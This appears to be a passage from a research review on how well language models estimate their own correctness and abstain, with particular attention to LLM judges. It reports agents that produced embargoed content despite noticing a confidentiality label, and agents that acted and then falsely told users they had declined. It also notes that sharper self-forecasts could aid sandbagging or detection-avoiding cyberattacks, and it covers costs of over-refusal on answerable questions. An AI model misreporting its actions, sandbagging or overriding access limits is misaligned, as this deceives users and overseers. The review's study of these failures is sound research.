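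*Generalized Correctness Models* trained one Qwen3-8B model on the past successes and failures of eight models. When trained only on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Refitting its scores reduced the error to 0.031, but this required labels for 5% of the TriviaQA data.

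This predictor also helped in deciding when to abstain. On MMLU, at a selective risk of 5%, it allowed 30 percentage points more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence.

### Self-knowledge or general difficulty?

The rodeo example doesn't show that P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, since an article with the answer in it makes the question easier for any model.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B). A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model gave its own questions the higher average, though only by about six percentage points. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both models should have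 scored the same set higher.

Then they swapped the training data, so that each model learned to predict either its own successes or the other's.

| Starting model | AUROC for predicting A's successes | AUROC for predicting B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B was better than A at predicting B, but the two were equally good at predicting A. If B were simply the better learner, it should have been better at predicting both, so this is some evidence of self-knowledge. The evidence is weak because a model that had learned only about the other one still did almost as well.

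Most later experiments that swapped one predicting model for another have found even less advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 did. *Generalized Correctness Models* found that when the predictors could see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B graded both models' answers better than Llama3-70B did, most likely because it knew more of the right answers.

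Kapoor and colleagues also trained a predictor on data in which they had replaced the model's answers with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels, so it could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It did about as well as the small network on unchanged features, though clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Much of what looks like confidence in an answer is therefore information about the question.

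The exception is the small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions where models differ, roughly 0.015 to 0.035 in AUROC when averaged over a model's layers. The advantage is close to zero in the early layers and grows with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from a model's own memory retrieval. Kadavath and colleagues' small gaps were on trivia, so the two studies agree quite well.

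For a judge, then, a stronger model will often give a better estimate of its reliability than the judge itself.

### Agreement among samples

When asked the same question several times, a model should give the same answer if it knows it and different answers if it is guessing. Agreement among the answers can therefore serve as a confidence score without any training. Some training methods also reward a model for matching the majority of its own answers.

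Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy of their distribution to measure a model's confidence. On trivia questions, answers were more likely to be correct when entropy was low. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor of correctness as models got bigger, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

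Simple agreement has the same problem with wording, since it works perfectly only when equivalent answers use identical words, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, is meant to solve this. It samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if a second model finds that each implies the other. The probability p(C) of a group C is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and the semantic entropy is

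H = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

If the token probabilities aren't available, each group's share of the samples can replace p(C). *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this version cluster-assignment entropy. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times in ten different wordings, and seven of the answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. The entropy is 3.32 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, but 0.88 bits if answers with the same meaning are grouped. If all ten answers meant Sydney, the entropy would be zero even though they were wrong.

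When a judge replies with one word, repeated sampling only estimates a probability that the developer may be able to read directly. Sampling adds more when the judge reasons before its verdict, because the reasoning can differ between runs. It also takes a lot of compute. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten samples per question and had another model compare their meanings. The resulting scores were often well calibrated but distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

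Some disagreement among a model's sampled answers doesn't come from missing knowledge. To show this, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second has several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, so the right response is to ask what the user means. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. None were reasoning models.

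The main score measures how much the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones are rejected. It is 1 if the answers are rejected in a perfect order and 0 if the order is random. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with a single answer and 0.429 on those with several, and it scored 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Semantic density, a related measure that was the best on single-answer questions, fell from 0.644 to 0.392 when several answers were valid. All 16 measures did worse on both the multiple-answer questions and the mixture than on the single-answer questions.

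A model that knows N equally good answers may give each a probability of 1/N, so its uncertainty is log N, which is too high because any of those answers would be right. When a question was ambiguous, however, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was too low.

Goloburda and colleagues tested question answering, not judging, but the same thing could easily happen to a judge with a vague grading standard. The judge might apply one reading of the standard every time, and its consistency would then hide the need to clarify the standard.

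### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Running a probe takes far less computation than repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses probes to estimate semantic entropy without drawing the samples, but most researchers train probes directly to predict whether an answer is right.

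Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They then averaged the states for the questions it went on to answer correctly, μ₁, and for those it got wrong, μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

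(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the state lies further towards the correct side.

The probe was trained on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On trivia, a classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe. On new factual subjects, the probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's by 10 to 22 points for birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 for the countries of cities, and 4 to 15 for Olympic medals. As few as 160 questions were enough to train a usable version.

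The probe also transferred to simple arithmetic but failed on the word problems in GSM8K, where no other method did well either. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same pattern with different models and a different method. A model can perhaps judge how hard a sum is from the size of its numbers, but a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet worked out. Many of the cases given to LLM judges, such as proofs, code and long arguments, are more like word problems than trivia.

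Even on facts, a probe may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of false answer. A model may invent a birthplace for a person it has never learned about, or it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has often seen the two names together. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer, and counted an error as based on a learned association if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers.

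Standard detection methods caught the invented answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on Llama-3-8B. For errors based on associations, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, sometimes no better than chance. After being trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of the questions that led to invented answers, but only 33% of those where an association had misled it.

Associated errors were also much more common for well-known subjects. For roughly the most popular third of subjects, the model was right 52% of the time, and 14% of its answers were associated errors, nearly a third of all its errors in that group. For the least popular subjects, the figure was about 1%. The internal signal seems to track whether the model is recalling something. Ashuach and colleagues' finding that the nouns and names in a question carry much of the predictive information also suggests this. Among false answers, a judge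 that relied on such a signal would be most likely to accept plausible ones about familiar things, and optimizing for the judge's approval would tend to favor the same errors.

Probes can also pick up cues that any reader could see in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this in a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. A probe read the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features of the text and 0.641 for a word-count classifier. The probe beat the classifier, but the size of its advantage is uncertain (between 0.03 and 0.21) because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Across questions, the hidden states did not predict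 correctness better than a fine-tuned language model that read the same text.

### A judge that approves everything

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied a task much closer to judging. A model read premises and a proposed conclusion, then had to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were copies of these with a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

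The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its verdicts did not separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. But the difference between its raw scores for YES and NO was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. The differences all fell on the YES side of the threshold, which was about 4.6 standard deviations from where it should have been.

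Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold, which raised accuracy to 81.0% on kinds of argument they hadn't used to set it. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy nearly as much, mainly by shifting the scores back towards the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, the distance between the scores and the threshold accounted for most of the differences in accuracy.

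A probe did better still, with an AUROC of 0.964. With the 8B model, the probe reached 0.989 and the plain YES/NO scores reached 0.980, so the probe added little. On a harder task, following a long path through a grid, the 0.6B model's scores and probe were both near chance, at 0.54 and 0.58, so no threshold could have helped.

A developer whose approval judge accepts too much should therefore look at the scores behind its verdicts before replacing it. Resetting the threshold takes some knowledge of the cases. Setting it at the median score worked as well as fitting it to labels, but exactly half of these conclusions were invalid. Nobody knows in advance what share of cases a deployed judge should reject.

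Developers of many leading models don't share token probabilities or hidden states, so most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives this lack of access as one reason researchers have turned to asking models to state their confidence in words or numbers.

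## Experiments on stated confidence and on declining to answer

A developer who can't access a model's probabilities or hidden states can still ask it to state its confidence, which is called verbalized confidence. A typical prompt tells the model to answer a question and then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right. Some prompts ask for words such as "likely" instead of a number. Others ask for the model's confidence before it has tried the task, or after showing it the finished answer in a new conversation.

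The model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its output. The number may depend on whatever made the answer right or wrong, but the model may also have learned that people who give answers tend to sound sure of them.

### Early experiments

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers. They first measured how often it was right on each type of problem. If it solved 61% of one type of subtraction, they labelled every answer of that type "61%" in the training data, including the wrong ones. They trained it only on addition and subtraction, then had it state its confidence on other problems.

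One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model scored 0.220, while a fixed probability chosen on the training problems scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155, no better than the fixed probability's 0.153. The model was underconfident on the questions with several answers. Its median accuracy was 65%, up from 21% on the training problems, and its confidence didn't rise enough to match.

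Later models could state a confidence without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which often distorts a model's probabilities. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, worked particularly well. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 when they estimated confidence from repeated answers, 0.234 when they asked for one guess and its probability, and 0.065 when they asked for four guesses and their probabilities. Listing alternatives seems to lower a model's stated confidence in its top guess, as it does for people.

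The ranking of answers by confidence hardly improved, though. Tian and colleagues averaged a system's accuracy as it declined more and more of its least confident answers, and got 0.752 with repeated answers and 0.763 with four guesses. A judge using the better prompt would state its confidence more accurately but be only slightly better at choosing which cases to decline.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found the same split between the two skills. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was much lower. Several prompts reduced the overconfidence. One asked for a confidence in each reasoning step and the product was the overall confidence, so ten steps at 95% each gave about 60%. But telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard, especially on questions that need professional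 knowledge. Methods with access to the model's probabilities did only a little better. In one comparison their AUROC was 0.605 against 0.522, and both figures are too low to be much use for deciding when to abstain.

### Recent models and very hard questions

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters still give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models asked to research a question routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. Frontier models differed greatly in the confidence they reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90% to 100% for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reported a wider range.

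The best results come from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Choosing randomly among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than this baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

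Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. It actually scored 0.103, and since lower is better, this shows some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The test makes this fairly easy, because a model can gain a lot just by recognizing that a sum is answerable and a question about the color of a kiosk isn't. A judge whose cases all look alike would have fewer such differences to use in setting its confidence.

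Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, is a tougher test. Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for the exam and calculates calibration error from the models' stated confidence. It groups answers by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and takes the root mean square of the gaps.

Part of that error may come from faults in the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions as written, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong if the answer key is faulty. The eight models they tested gained an average of 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy on the faulty items once these were corrected, so the original exam had probably made the models look more overconfident than they were.

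Calibration error on this exam will probably fall as models improve, even if they learn nothing about their own limits. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives a top accuracy of 8.3% when the exam came out and 48.4% in February 2026. If the top models had always stated 90% confidence, the gap between their confidence and accuracy would still have shrunk from about 82 points to 42. Even a perfect calibration score would be weak evidence that a model knows its limits, because a model can get one by always stating its average accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

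Training can improve a model's stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors came with low confidence after calibration training, and its reasoning was no less accurate than before.

### Betting on future success

In most of these experiments, researchers asked the model about an answer it had already given. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their own performance, as Kadavath and colleagues had with P(IK), but on programming tasks and with something at stake.

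In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and tried to solve them in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at it. The Claude models were an exception. The more capable ones were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

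In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts one at a time, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 if it succeeded on an accepted contract and lost $1 if it failed. The model could see its earlier decisions, its submitted code, the results and its total profit. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract therefore had an expected profit of zero, the same as declining every contract, while a model that perfectly predicted its own successes would average $4.50. They ran 512 sequences of nine contracts.

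With equal stakes, the rule from Chow's work is to accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. Given the probabilities they stated, the models chose roughly as if they were maximizing expected utility with some aversion to risk. But those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

Experience helped some models but not others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Every model's average forecast remained above 50%, even after it had seen itself fail half the time.

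The models that earned more had barely improved at telling which tasks they could do. They had mostly become more selective. Suppose a model is offered ten contracts, each of which earns $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. It can fulfil five of them, and three of those are among the five it ranks highest. Accepting all ten earns nothing, while accepting only the top five earns $3 and loses $2, for a profit of $1 from the same ranking. Sonnet 3.5 had in effect raised its threshold for accepting contracts, and a low threshold is easier to fix than a poor ranking. It could do this because it learned the result of every contract it accepted, whereas an approval judge often never finds out whether it was right.

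A model's verbalized confidence strongly predicted which contracts it would take, which is evidence that the stated numbers are meaningful. Barkan and colleagues note that better forecasts would also carry dangers. An agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid attempts likely to fail and be detected, and a model trying to score below its true ability on a test could hit its target score more precisely.

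A developer might also want to know whether a model is suited to a whole type of work. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) described tasks to a model and asked it to rate its skill at them. They used 316 tasks built from tables of data, such as predicting one survey answer from the others. The model's ratings were a comparatively poor guide to its performance, and its performance on related tasks wasn't a good guide either. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset.

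The probabilities that the models gave for individual cases were more useful. They were badly calibrated, but more extreme predictions were more often right. This pattern was strongest on tasks where the model was already good, so the signal is weaker on the tasks where it would be most useful for deciding when to abstain.

### Does doing the work help?

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software over many steps. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the model learned more about the problem, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all made by OpenAI, the estimates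 were significantly better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones after submission than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks at first, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but by the end they were confident about both. Several ranked tasks much better again after they had submitted their work and the researchers asked them to reflect on it.

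Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar study that comes closer to judging. One agent wrote a patch for each of 100 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could read the code but couldn't run tests.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before any work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
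|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before there was a patch, although with only 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

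Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell by similar amounts for successes and failures. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in Sonnet models. The two results needn't conflict, because the tasks here were harder and the models were different. In neither study did a change in confidence during a task reliably predict failure.

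Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence. Under the ordinary prompt, 72% of estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, so a judge that approved patches at a threshold of 70% would have accepted most of the failures. The bug-finding prompt cut that share to 45%, but each review cost a little over twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence equally for good and bad patches, and simply refitting the original scores gave much better calibration. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches, which suggests that they found real problems, though the sample is again too small to be sure.

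In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Using them as a panel of reviewers therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Questions that a model should decline

A model can also abstain without giving a number. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It groups the questions into six kinds. The dog question comes from the paper, and the other examples are illustrations.

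| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What did Socrates dream the night before his trial? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The model's information may be out of date | Who won this morning's election? |
| The answer depends on personal views | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| A necessary fact is missing | How much of a drug should I give my dog, at 5 mg per kg? |
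| The meaning is unclear | How long is *Dune*? |

They also made ordinary mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. An answer counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

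The models were good at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows, but often bad at it on the other kinds of questions. They almost never abstained on one dataset of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored nearly the same on average. Models that gave better answers weren't reliably better at abstaining.

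Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions they should have declined. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their answers had improved. When a question left out necessary facts, they often made them up. Letting one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

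A likely cause is that training for reasoning rewards correct final answers on problems that nearly always have one. Checkpoints from Tülu 3, an open training project, support this. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then worsened when it learned from automatically checked answers. However, the 24% figure comes from only two models, both much weaker than today's best, and tests that varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Reasoning training can therefore damage abstention, but it may not always do so.

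How a question is asked also affects whether models abstain. A prompt that described when to decline raised abstention for both ordinary and reasoning models. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain to medical multiple-choice questions helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. An approval judge that can answer only yes or no lacks this option, and adding it takes almost no effort. It may not be enough, though, because Kadavath and colleagues' models chose "none of the above" too rarely.

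### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it didn't notice the problem, or it may notice and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second failure in reasoning models, which often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave models questions with missing information and measured separately whether they noticed the gap in their reasoning and whether they declined to answer in their final response. A language model read the reasoning traces to determine whether the gap had been noticed. The researchers also tried two remedies. One was a prompt telling the model to check first that it had all the necessary information. The other, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to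 begin by declaring the question answerable or unanswerable, and to stop immediately if it was unanswerable.

The table shows the outcomes per 100 such questions, calculated from their rates. It counts every abstention as a case where the model had noticed the problem, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

| Model | Method | Didn't notice | Noticed but answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
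| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt | 43.5 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Prompt | 27.2 | 7.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1 | 0.5 | 72.4 |

Without help, both models declined only about 40% of the questions on which they had noticed a problem. A prompt fixed most of this failure, and training fixed nearly all the rest. Failure to notice problems was harder to fix. The prompt helped here too, so the models must have missed some problems simply because they hadn't looked for them. But Qwen noticed no more problems after training than it did with the prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of them.

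The size of the gap depends on what counts as noticing. Reasoning models also voice doubts about questions they can answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken. A system that declined whenever the reasoning contained a doubt would therefore decline too often.

Judges can have the same gap between what they recognize and how they rule. Two of Xu's fact-checking judges ruled for one side, then recognized that the evidence conflicted when he asked them directly. Asking a judge whether it can decide a case before asking for its verdict is easy to try.

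*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that take actions, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one version of each pair. The other version differs in a single detail that means the agent should refuse or ask, such as a missing amount, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

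Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, the highest of 17 models, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. They recognized missing tools most often and conflicting evidence least often. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

In some of these tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had begun. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output but continued anyway. The agent therefore had the information, but may not have understood it. Some individual runs give clearer evidence of understanding. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

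Other agents noticed the problem only after they had acted. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined. An approval judge must check before it approves, because a correct objection afterwards may not undo the action.

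### The cost of refusing too much

Gu and colleagues' training also made the models decline some questions that had enough information. On such questions, the share that Qwen answered fell from 100% to 94.7%, and the share it got right fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. DeepSeek's answer rate fell to 92.4%. These losses matter more when missing information is rare, as it may be in practice. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 questions lack something essential. At the rates above, the trained Qwen model would correctly decline about 36 of them, but it would also decline about 50 of the 950 answerable questions. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and a person who had to handle them might start to ignore them.

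Models can also refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to what they know. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. Counting refusals would have made these models look more aware of their limits than they were.

Results for the two leading agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment show how much the right balance between acting and declining depends on the setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it should decline, while Opus 4.7 managed 76.5% and 79.0%. If the two kinds of task are equally common, Opus is the better choice once a wrong action is slightly worse than a missed task. If only one task in 20 should be declined, Opus is better only when a wrong action is at least about 20 times as bad as a missed task. (This counts every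 failure to decline properly as a wrong action, though in some cases the agent merely stopped without saying why.) Wrongly deleting a company's records is probably more than 20 times as bad as missing a task, but wrongly drafting a routine email is nowhere near that bad.

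## Judges compared with experts on questions they cannot answer

In most of these experiments, models assessed their own answers or decided whether to answer at all. An LLM judge usually grades another model's work, and it might do this well even on questions it would get wrong itself, because spotting a mistake can be easier than producing a correct answer. To test this, researchers need expert grades for the same responses and a record of which questions the judge can answer.

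Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected both. The figures here come from their revised version of April 2026.

### Finance questions with expert grades

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense is $7,875, because the accounting standard lets the company spread the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. A judge that doesn't know this rule may accept a neat calculation based on a different rule.

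Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and the researchers corrected 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned, including one that gave an area of zero for a triangle whose area is 3. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses, 960 of them about finance. Human graders who could see the reference answer gave each response three grades of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The researchers excluded the 14% of cases where the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

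Five of the six models then acted as judges. They graded each response with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer. Cohen's κ measures how far a judge and the experts agree beyond chance. If they agree on a share p_o of the responses and would agree on a share p_e by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to the judge's own earlier attempt at the question.

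| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own answer | Right: expert's answer | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer | Wrong: expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

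Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the experts much less on questions the judges had got wrong themselves than on those they had got right, and did little better than chance on the former. The fifth, Yi, judged both kinds of question poorly.

GPT-4o's lack of knowledge is a better explanation for its lower agreement with the experts on questions it had got wrong than those questions being harder to grade. When the prompt included the expert's answer, GPT-4o agreed with the experts at least as well on these questions as on the others. Part of that improvement is to be expected, though, because the experts had graded with the same reference answers.

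Some judge prompts tell the model to work out its own answer first, but this didn't solve the problem. In a second test, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference raised its κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't, where it was comparing both responses with a wrong answer. On average, the judges were also more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves.

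### How a good overall score hides the failure

Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.47 for all responses, much higher than the 0.16 for questions it had answered incorrectly. One reason is that it had answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so the others counted for less. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of the responses to questions it can answer and on 50% of the rest. If it can answer 70% of the questions, its overall agreement is 81.5%. If it can answer 90%, its overall agreement rises to 90.5%, although it is still guessing on the questions it cannot answer.

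A judge can also get a higher overall κ by telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose 100 responses are to easy questions, 90 of them right, and 100 are to hard questions, 10 of them right. A judge that approves every response to an easy question and rejects every response to a hard one agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Its κ is 0.8 overall but zero within each group, because it can't tell right responses from wrong ones in either group. Something like this may have happened with Yi, whose overall κ of 0.38 was higher than its κ on either group in the table.

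Errors can be just as concentrated in newer judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was 97.0% accurate on a classification task, but 103 of its 108 errors fell in one subset, where its accuracy was 63.5%. In most of those errors, GPT-5.5 was too lenient.

### Too generous without a reference

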